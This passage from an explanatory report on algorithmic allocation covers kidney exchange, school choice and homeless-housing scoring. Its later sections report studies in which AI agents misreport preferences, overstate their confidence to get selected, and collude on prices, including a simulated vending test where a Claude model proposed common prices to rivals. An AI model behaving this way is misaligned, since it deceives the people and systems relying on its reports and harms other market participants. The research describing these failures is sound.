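With only 3,960 examples, the models improved a great deal. They began to choose lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents about as often as people did. They also began to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in over three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

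The last row is the most useful for anyone designing an allocator. A decision tree trained on the same answers did about as well as the best language model, and a committee can read, argue about and amend it because it is a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients.

### When the only difference is blame

More recent models do choose at random, at least when the patients differ only in whether they contributed to their illness. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They ran seven both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in all. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and other developers have released newer models too.

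In the main scenario, two patients need the same kidney. They have the same outlook, but one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs, which can damage the kidneys. The participant can choose either patient or "decide randomly". In an earlier study, 67.6 per cent of people chose the patient without this history, 3.2 per cent chose the other, and the rest left it to chance. The models left it to chance 82.6 per cent of the time.

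In a related scenario, the models rated patients about as responsible for their own habits as people did (4.43 out of 5, against 4.42), but rated it much more unfair to allocate a kidney on that basis (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). Extended reasoning raised most models' ratings of responsibility and made them slightly more likely to decide randomly. The researchers also examined written reasoning from five configurations. When a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose the lottery, it almost always mentioned that responsibility in its reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. The researchers classified most of these responses with a simple keyword search, so the exact share is uncertain.

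Some models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4-mini chose the one with it about a fifth of the time. When the patient had no access to information about the risk, the share of the models' answers favouring the other patient fell from 24.2 to 7.5 per cent, while people's answers barely changed.

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues, three of whom worked on both studies, explain that patients in the earlier study differed in age, dependents and health, which gave models a reason to choose one over another. The contrast between the studies remains when the option is reworded. Five of the newer models, most of them tested both with and without reasoning, chose it 79.3 per cent of the time when it was worded "decide randomly" and 73.5 per cent when it was worded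 "flip a coin". But only one model, Llama 3.3, appears in both studies, so the change could also come from newer training. Testing the newer models on the older questions would help to separate the two explanations.

In the main tests, a model answered many related questions in one conversation. When it instead saw each question alone, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent, which was still about twice the human rate.

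Not every such gap is an error by the model. The American points table and the British score give no weight to drinking or smoking, so a model that does not allocate by blame is closer to existing exchange policy than most of the people surveyed are. Hosseini and colleagues say they aim to describe the difference, not to endorse either side.

### Ranking patients from the waiting list

Murray and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all since replaced, on records of real American donors and patients. They measured reliability and fairness between groups, but not agreement with people, because they had no human comparison group.

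The first task was to decide whether a kidney suited a patient. The researchers counted a match as suitable if the donor and patient had compatible blood types and differed by less than 12.5 cm in height and less than 15 kg in weight. The models were right 69 to 78 per cent of the time without these criteria and 80 to 88 per cent with them. With the criteria, Claude never approved an unsuitable match, but it rejected half of the suitable ones. Adding worked examples helped Claude and slightly helped Gemini, but made GPT-4o worse. A few lines of ordinary code would apply the three criteria without mistakes. The test used only 25 pairings, and current models would probably do much better on it.

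In the second task, the models had to pick the best of 15 suitable patients for each of 20 kidneys. The researchers ran each case 15 times, shuffling the order of the patients. White patients made up 41 per cent of the candidates. The table shows how often the models picked a white patient, first with all the facts and then without blood type, height and weight.

| | All facts | Without the three medical facts |
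|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 27% | 47% |

Leaving these facts out changed the results greatly, and in opposite directions for different models, even though every candidate already met the medical criteria and the omission should have mattered little. The changes are less dramatic than they look, because Claude's amounts to about five of the 20 kidneys going to someone else. Equal shares may not be the fair result either, since groups may differ in waiting time or other relevant ways. Still, a hospital would not expect leaving three columns out of a spreadsheet to change who was favoured.

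The models also ranked all 15 patients. GPT-4o's rankings varied most from run to run, so a patient's place on its list depended partly on which run was used, whereas a fixed score would always give the same ranking for the same data.

### Dividing goods among several people

Choosing between patients is a narrow test, because the harder questions of fairness concern a whole plan. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, to divide goods among people who valued them differently. In one of their examples, two people share three goods:

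| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first person | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Value to the second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Each of the following divisions is fair by some standard. Giving goods 1 and 3 to the first person and good 2 to the second produces the largest total, 120, but splits it 80 to 40. Giving good 3 to the first person and good 1 to the second, and throwing good 2 away, leaves them equal at 35 each. Giving good 1 to the first person and the rest to the second gives the worse-off person 45, the most possible.

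People in an earlier experiment often chose equality even when it lowered the total. In one problem, only one division made everyone exactly equal, and 33 per cent of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models mostly favoured a large total, or a division in which nobody would rather have somebody else's share.

However, the result changed when the researchers asked the models to choose from a menu of divisions instead of proposing one. GPT-4o then chose the equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in each problem, and Claude chose it more than 70 per cent of the time overall. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. In their explanations, the models tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, and they sometimes compared numbers wrongly. This suggests that the divisions GPT-4o and Claude proposed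 reflected a poor search at least as much as a view of fairness. A kidney exchange solver separates the two, because its weights express the priorities and its search finds the best plan for them.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes a longer simulation in which 20 models repeatedly assigned work to recipients. Many favoured efficiency over fairness, and a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it allocated the work.

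More capable models don't seem to agree with people more, either. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates sharing treasure and asked whether its share was acceptable or whether it would like to swap. They put the same questions to 150 people. The small model Phi-4 agreed with people 67 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the much more capable GPT-5.6-Terra and 55 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When participants could see only their own share, people accepted moderately fair shares 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra.

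The standard a model applied also depended on the wording of the question. The researchers analysed the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, with the other shares hidden, these models mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered only their own gain. A hospital may therefore choose a standard of fairness unintentionally, by asking a model "Is this offer acceptable?" rather than "Would another patient's offer be better?"

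### What does matching a survey prove?

These studies measure agreement in different ways, and the most common measure favours models that ignore minority views. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose patient A and 40 choose patient B. A model that always answers A agrees with 60 of them. A model that answers A 60 per cent of the time reproduces the split exactly but agrees with only 52 people on average, 36 who chose A and 16 who chose B. Training for accuracy therefore pushes a model towards always giving the majority's answer. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4, it improved on some questions mainly by copying the most common human response.

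Individuals don't always answer consistently either. If someone departs from their usual answers 15 per cent of the time, which is within the range Keswani and colleagues found, even a perfect model of their usual views will be wrong on 15 per cent of their answers. The fine-tuned Qwen model's 77 per cent could be close to the best possible score or well short of it, and nobody can tell which without asking the same people again.

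Failing a survey test is stronger evidence about a model than passing one. If a model picks the wrong patient where nine in ten people agree, something is wrong with it. A model that matches the majority on every question may still choose differently when a hospital words the question another way, and the survey may include factors, such as drinking, that a programme has decided to leave out.

### Leaving the choice to a stated rule

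A hospital could use a language model without letting it choose patients. The model would gather facts or draft a rule, people would approve its work, and an ordinary optimiser would make the allocation. In a kidney exchange, the model might read doctors' notes to find out why offers fell through, or suggest weights for the committee to consider. The optimiser would then find the best plan, and outsiders could check it against the published weights.

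One advantage of a draft is that people can see a bad priority in it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to choose patients with fewer dependents was discovered only through repeated testing. If a model drafted a points table that subtracted points for each child, a committee member would notice at once.

A readable rule can predict people's choices as well as a less readable one, as the decision tree showed. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes explicit models, fitted to individuals' kidney choices, that predicted those choices at least as accurately as the alternatives did. The data came from only 15 people in one study and 40 in another.

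In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tested part of this design on kidneys from deceased donors, without a matching solver. Their program decides whether a kidney should stay in the normal order or leave it early because hospitals are likely to keep refusing it. From past records, it learned readable rules that predict the chance, *p*, that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a kidney in order has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, since the kidney may go to waste. Skipping patients has an expected loss of β*p*, where β measures how bad it is to skip them needlessly. Staying in order is better when *p* is above 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, which puts the threshold at two thirds.

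Each rule also comes with a range for *p*, and the program acts on a rule only if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. With a range of 0.38 to 0.65, it recommends that the kidney leave the normal order, but with a range of 0.49 to 0.71, which crosses the threshold, it makes no recommendation. On 21,574 past kidneys, rules of this kind settled 93.5 per cent of cases and left the rest for review. The program was right 80.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for a more complex program that is hard to read.

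People can check 113 rules far more easily than 21,574 decisions. In a separate step, an agent built on the language model GPT-6 compared the rules with medical research and recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight was to offer otherwise good kidneys out of the usual order when a blood test suggested recent injury. Hospitals had often refused such kidneys, but newer studies suggest that many work well after a transplant.

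The evidence is limited because the agent chose both the research papers and the criteria for judging the rules, and doctors have yet to review its advice thoroughly. By the study's error rates, about 2,400 kidneys, or roughly three in ten of those flagged, would have left the normal order even though they found a patient within 100 offers. The researchers estimate that their program could have flagged about 3,700 of the kidneys wasted in 2023, but flagging a kidney doesn't place it, and the program doesn't recommend who should receive it.

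Dividing the work doesn't remove the model's influence either. Staff would have to check the facts a model extracts, much as laboratories already check proposed matches. Drafting needs similar care, because the standard a model applies depends on the wording of the request. A committee could word the request several ways and test each draft on past match runs before adopting one.

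## Do the same problems appear when other goods are allocated by algorithm?

School districts and homelessness services also use algorithms to ration things that people can't simply buy. In Boston, parents gamed the assignment of school places much as hospitals gamed kidney exchange, so the city changed its rule. Questionnaires that rank homeless people for housing have proved harder to fix, partly because no laboratory test can confirm the answers. Researchers have also studied markets in which the participants are AI agents, language-model programs that act on somebody's behalf.

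### Boston's rule punished honest parents

Until 2005, Boston assigned school places by Immediate Acceptance, which settles all first choices before any second choices. Suppose a family prefers a popular school across town to the school on its own street. If it ranks them in that order and loses the lottery for the popular school, the nearby one may already be full of children who live further away but ranked it first. The family would then have done better to rank the nearby school first.

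Boston's school guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their first choice. A parents' group in the city's West Zone suggested pairing a popular first choice with a "safe" second one.

In 2003 a group of economists told the city that this was a flaw, and officials asked for proof from Boston's own records. For *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues studied 15,135 students who applied for kindergarten, sixth grade or ninth grade in 2001–02. They couldn't know what each family truly wanted, so they looked for a choice that is a mistake whatever the family wants. If more children rank a school first than it has places, ranking it second is useless, because it will be full before anyone looks at second choices.

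About 19 per cent of the students (2,910) listed two such schools as their top two choices. Of these, 782 ended up with no place, and 63 of those would have had one if they had left out the wasted second choice. That is a small number, but it covers only the harm from one visible mistake and leaves out families who got a place they liked less because they had ranked a safe school first.

Other parents clearly understood the rule. At the Lyndon, a popular elementary school with 50 places, 151 families ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second. When the researchers asked officials whether every nearby family ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority. The gap between first and second choices was smaller at popular schools that admitted children from the whole city and had no neighbourhood parents' group to pass on advice. At the Timilty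 middle school, which had 263 places, 618 children ranked it first and another 536 wasted their second choice on it.

The old rule therefore favoured families who knew how it worked, and this argument was critical in Boston's decision to change it. The researchers were also advocates, since they had proposed the alternatives themselves, but their counts came from the district's own data. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted for Deferred Acceptance. Under this rule, a child who is rejected by one school has full priority at the next, so families can safely rank schools in their true order of preference.

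The old rule's results also looked better than they were. Between 77 and 86 per cent of students received their stated first choice, but many families had stated a first choice they thought they could get. A kidney platform's match rate can mislead in a similar way, because it covers only the pairs that hospitals chose to enter.

### Can parents check the result?

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues had the rule and the district's records, far more information than parents had, but still couldn't reproduce 8.3 per cent of kindergarten assignments, 7.2 per cent in sixth grade and 5.9 per cent in ninth. After long discussions with staff, they attributed the differences to assignments made by hand, inconsistent definitions of a sibling and unwritten policies.

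*Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) describes school assignments that went wrong. In Gothenburg, Sweden, a new computer system miscalculated the distance to schools in 2020 and produced nearly 450 incorrect assignments. In Washington, D.C., officials let seven politically connected families bypass the school lottery in 2015. After this became public, the new schools chancellor bypassed the same lottery for his daughter.

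Sirguiado and Xie prove that under Deferred Acceptance, an official can't favour a child without some family being able to tell, as long as every family can see where all the children went. Each family can then check that no child with lower priority got a school that their own child would have preferred. Any other result that passes all these checks gives no child a better school than the correct result does, so an official can't use one to help a friend.

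This is consistent with the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, in which no two students could prove an error under Deferred Acceptance. That error gave all three a worse school, and Sirguiado and Xie count only departures that benefit somebody. Their result also depends on what families can see. If families see only their own child's assignment, Deferred Acceptance is easier to abuse than two rival rules. If it uses a lottery and families can't see one another's numbers, it loses its advantage over those rivals even when the full list of assignments is public.

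New York City assigns about 150,000 students a year to schools by Deferred Acceptance and uses random numbers to break ties. Marian (2023) recounts in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* that the education department first refused to show families even their own numbers, saying parents wouldn't understand such long strings of characters. Parents filed freedom-of-information requests until it released them. Marian, a computer scientist, then used admission results that parents had submitted to a survey to work out how the system sorted the strings. Only the first few characters matter. A number that begins with "3a" ranks at about the 23rd percentile, where lower is better.

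Students can see their random number before they apply, and New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* explains how schools use it. Seeing the number helps students decide which schools to list, since they can list only 12. In 2021, 7 per cent of high-school applicants, close to 5,000 students, got none of their choices. A student with a poor number can add less popular schools to the list, still in their true order of preference. The model in *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) supports showing numbers early, because when students in the model couldn't see them, some crowded into the same schools and left seats empty elsewhere.

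Knowing the number doesn't prove that the draw was fair or that the city followed its rule. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* proposes publishing the lowest score that earned a place at each school and asking students to apply to one school at a time. Together, these steps let students check the result and whether the promised procedure was used. A laboratory experiment supported the proposal.

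### Questionnaires that rank homeless people

Nearly everyone on a housing list wants a home, so housing services try to measure need rather than rely on people's preferences. *CES Racial Equity Analysis 2019* (2019) notes that the American housing department requires local services to use a coordinated assessment of the people who seek help. For years the most common tool was the VI-SPDAT, a short interview about a person's health, housing history and risks. In the version for single adults, a score of 8 or more out of 17 pointed towards permanent supportive housing, 4 to 7 towards temporary help with rent, and anything lower towards no housing help. The developers meant services to combine the score with other information, but many used it alone.

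*Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* examined records of 1,495 people interviewed between 2014 and 2016 and found that their total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. This is weaker evidence against the tool than it sounds, because people with high scores were supposed to get the most help, which should make them less likely to return. Even a good measure of need could therefore fail this test. Petry, Hill and colleagues, who compared scores with returns to homelessness in 16 American communities between 2015 and 2018, warn that the limits of administrative data kept their analysis from being a formal test of validity.

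Poor reliability is a more serious problem. A person should get about the same score whoever conducts the interview, but the study of 1,495 people also found problems with reliability, as did a later study that the National Low Income Housing Coalition summarised in *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025). With a cutoff at 8, recording one answer differently can decide whether someone is considered for a permanent home.

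The first evidence of racial bias was anecdotal, with local services reporting in 2019 that assessments seemed to put white people ahead of Black and Indigenous people. By 2021, community-level studies consistently showed racial bias, according to Homeless Hub (2021). In Los Angeles, which used the same family of questionnaires, researchers set out to recommend changes that would reduce bias and improve access for several groups (USC CAIS, *CESTTRR Final Report 2023*, 2023).

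Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the interview with a model that estimates a person's risk from the county's own records. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) found that the new model's scores were similar across racial groups, while the old questionnaire had tended to give white clients higher scores than Black clients. Staff decisions also followed the new scores more closely. But the researchers found no evidence that the racial gap in who received housing had narrowed. They attributed this partly to a backup survey, which staff used for people with too few records, and partly to eligibility factors such as chronic homelessness and veteran status, which still limited who qualified.

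These studies focused on accuracy and bias, and there is much less evidence about manipulation. But applicants who learn that illness raises their score have a reason to exaggerate it, and caseworkers who want a client housed have a reason to coach them, much as heart doctors had a reason to use balloon pumps. Applicants may also understate their problems, because the interview asks about subjects that are hard to discuss with a stranger. County records are harder to manipulate, but people who avoid hospitals have few of them.

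### When the participants are AI agents

Families or hospitals could one day let AI agents apply on their behalf. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested how such agents would behave, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Five agents competed for five places in a job market, a high-school admission or a nursery allocation. Each agent knew everyone's preferences and submitted a ranking. The researchers ran every setting 100 times and compared the agents with people in earlier experiments.

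| Rule | Can lying help? | Agents who told the truth | People who told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns in random order | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred Acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Deferred Acceptance, adjusted for efficiency | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |

Under the old Boston rule, the agents misreported heavily. Misreporting often got an agent a better place than it would have had if every agent had been honest, at the expense of others. A rule that people seldom exploit may therefore fail once they delegate reporting their preferences to software. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets of AI agents may need stricter guarantees of strategyproofness than markets of people.

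The agents often made themselves worse off when they misreported under the adjusted version of Deferred Acceptance. Gemini told the truth only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time under top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule in which students swap priorities in cycles. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the researchers described the same problem as a job market. Some agents recognised the rules by name, presumably from their training data, so they might be less truthful under a strategyproof rule that nobody has written about. Real applicants rarely know everyone else's preferences, which makes profitable lies harder to find.

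The way a designer explains a rule matters too. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on rules under which honesty is always best. Under Deferred Acceptance, the models ranked 4.2 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order. A short statement that a rejection only moves the application on to the next choice cut this to 0.2 per cent. Asking the models to plan through the rounds, or to think about what their rivals would do, made them play worse overall.

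In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, all four models bid too low on average, by between $0.50 and $5.30 on items worth up to $49. When the price rose step by step and they only had to choose whether to stay or leave, the average error fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. Their written plans did not show a similar gain in understanding, so a designer can't judge from an agent's explanation whether it will play well. More capable models were already close to bidding honestly and had little to gain from the rising-price format.

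Agents also exaggerate when they are selected based on their own reports. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested this by asking a model to report its confidence under different rewards, while holding the evidence and its initial confidence fixed. The model overstated its confidence when a higher report could get it chosen. A common remedy is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the agent is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under this penalty, an agent does best by reporting honestly if nothing else is at stake. But an agent that is 60 per cent sure and reports 80 per cent raises its average penalty by only 0.04, so it benefits from exaggerating if being chosen is worth more than that. In the experiments, such penalties reduced the exaggeration but didn't eliminate it, and rules that also offset the gain from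 being chosen worked better.

### Do AI agents collude?

A strategyproof rule protects against one participant lying but not against several acting together, a risk that appears in price experiments with AI agents. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight reduced the collusion, but pressure to perform could sustain it. Colluding sellers often earned less overall. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also found that prices settled less well at the competitive level in markets of AI agents than in markets of people.

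*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a February 2026 test in which the company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 manage a simulated vending business. The model proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Agents may also be able to coordinate without communicating, as firms run by language models did when they divided up markets in an earlier experiment that *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on.

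Collusion between AI agents depends heavily on how many there are and how much they value future profits. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22 per cent with two agents that valued future profits, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. When one of two agents valued only present profits, the rise was 10 per cent.

Agents that set prices may keep them high because they are colluding or because they never learned to undercut one another. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), agents trained in two different ways earned the same profits when paired with copies of themselves. Only those trained against a rival that cheated learned to punish price cuts, and they did so in just four of nine training runs. An overseer who looks only at prices can't tell which explanation is right. Economists had the same difficulty with hospitals,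 because transplant records don't show why hospitals kept their easy-to-match pairs.

Kidney exchange has no prices to fix, but hospitals' agents could still agree to match the easy pairs privately and send the platform only the hard-to-match ones. The experiments on prices and school places don't show how likely that is.

### Where the comparison with kidneys breaks down

Hospitals gain little by inventing a match in kidney exchange because laboratories test compatibility before surgery, so the designers of exchange rules could concentrate on the pairs that hospitals hide. Families can also make false claims to priority in school choice. In *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) mention false addresses in England and false income claims in Ahmedabad, India, where officials cancelled the admissions. Rewarding full participation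 does not stop such claims, and a proof that an assignment is optimal is worth less when the data may be false.

Their remedy is to check a claim only when it could change which children a school holds at that step of Deferred Acceptance. In simulations, this took about one check per student, 76.3 per cent fewer than checking every claim. Checking only the children who end up with places isn't enough, because a false claim can push another child out early, even if the child who made it later gets nothing. The method assumes that every check gives the right answer. Officials can verify an address, but often can't verify what a homeless person says about an assault or an untreated illness.

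Hospitals are also few and use the same platform regularly, which credits and "all in" contracts rely on. A family with one child may apply to schools only once or twice, and a homeless person hopes never to apply for housing again. In these cases the lesson about credits largely doesn't apply, and a rule has to make honesty safe every time, as Boston's new one does. AI agents could deal with one another far more often than hospitals do, but a debt would have little force if an owner could replace the indebted agent with a new one. Repeated dealings among a few participants also make collusion easier, as the pricing experiments suggest.

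Because payment for kidneys is banned, kidney platforms have to decide how to weigh patients' claims against each other. Public school places and supportive housing aren't for sale either, so the lesson about choosing weights openly carries over well to them. It matters less where an algorithm sells the good, as in online advertising, because the price largely determines who gets it. Designers there have to worry about sellers who fix prices, auctioneers who invent bids and buyers who can't afford to take part.

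An exchange algorithm also solves a stated problem exactly. An outsider can check a proof that the plan is the best one for that problem, so if the plan looks wrong, the fault lies in the objective, the data or what people did afterwards. Deferred Acceptance has the same advantage, although Boston's staff still placed some children by hand. A housing questionnaire doesn't solve an exact problem, because nobody has defined vulnerability precisely enough to prove that the right person came first. The same is true of a language model that chooses patients directly. Proofs are less useful for checking these allocators, so overseers have to compare results across groups and over time, as Cheng and colleagues did.

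### What the EU AI Act will require

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare, and AI that triages emergency patients or assigns students to schools. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

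The Act doesn't name organ allocation. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Its duties would therefore probably apply to an allocator that learned its weights from old records, but might not apply to a solver that follows a published points table.

For the systems it does cover, the Act regulates the choice of objective mainly by requiring developers to document what the system is designed to optimise, how much its parameters matter and which trade-offs they made. Developers must also examine training data for bias. If such a rule had applied to Britain's liver score, the developers would have had to record why it counted only five years of survival. But the documentation goes to regulators, not patients, and nobody has to ask patients whether the objective is right. Public bodies must assess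 the effects on people's rights before they first use such a system, and people seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

The Act also requires that the system log events automatically and that a person be able to understand, override or stop it. An override would have helped the British doctors who could see that the liver score was wrong, but overrides also let American procurement staff skip thousands of patients. The logs will help only if they record what the program recommended, who changed the order and why.

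Strategic behaviour is harder for the Act to cover. Developers must plan for foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include the results of predictable human behaviour and of interaction with other AI systems. A careful developer could read this as a reason to test how applicants, or their agents, will game a score. The security rules target unauthorised outsiders who tamper with a system, but a hospital that enters only its hardest-to-match pairs is an authorised user supplying accurate data. Developers must also monitor their systems after release, but the platform's logs do not record pairs that a hospital withholds.
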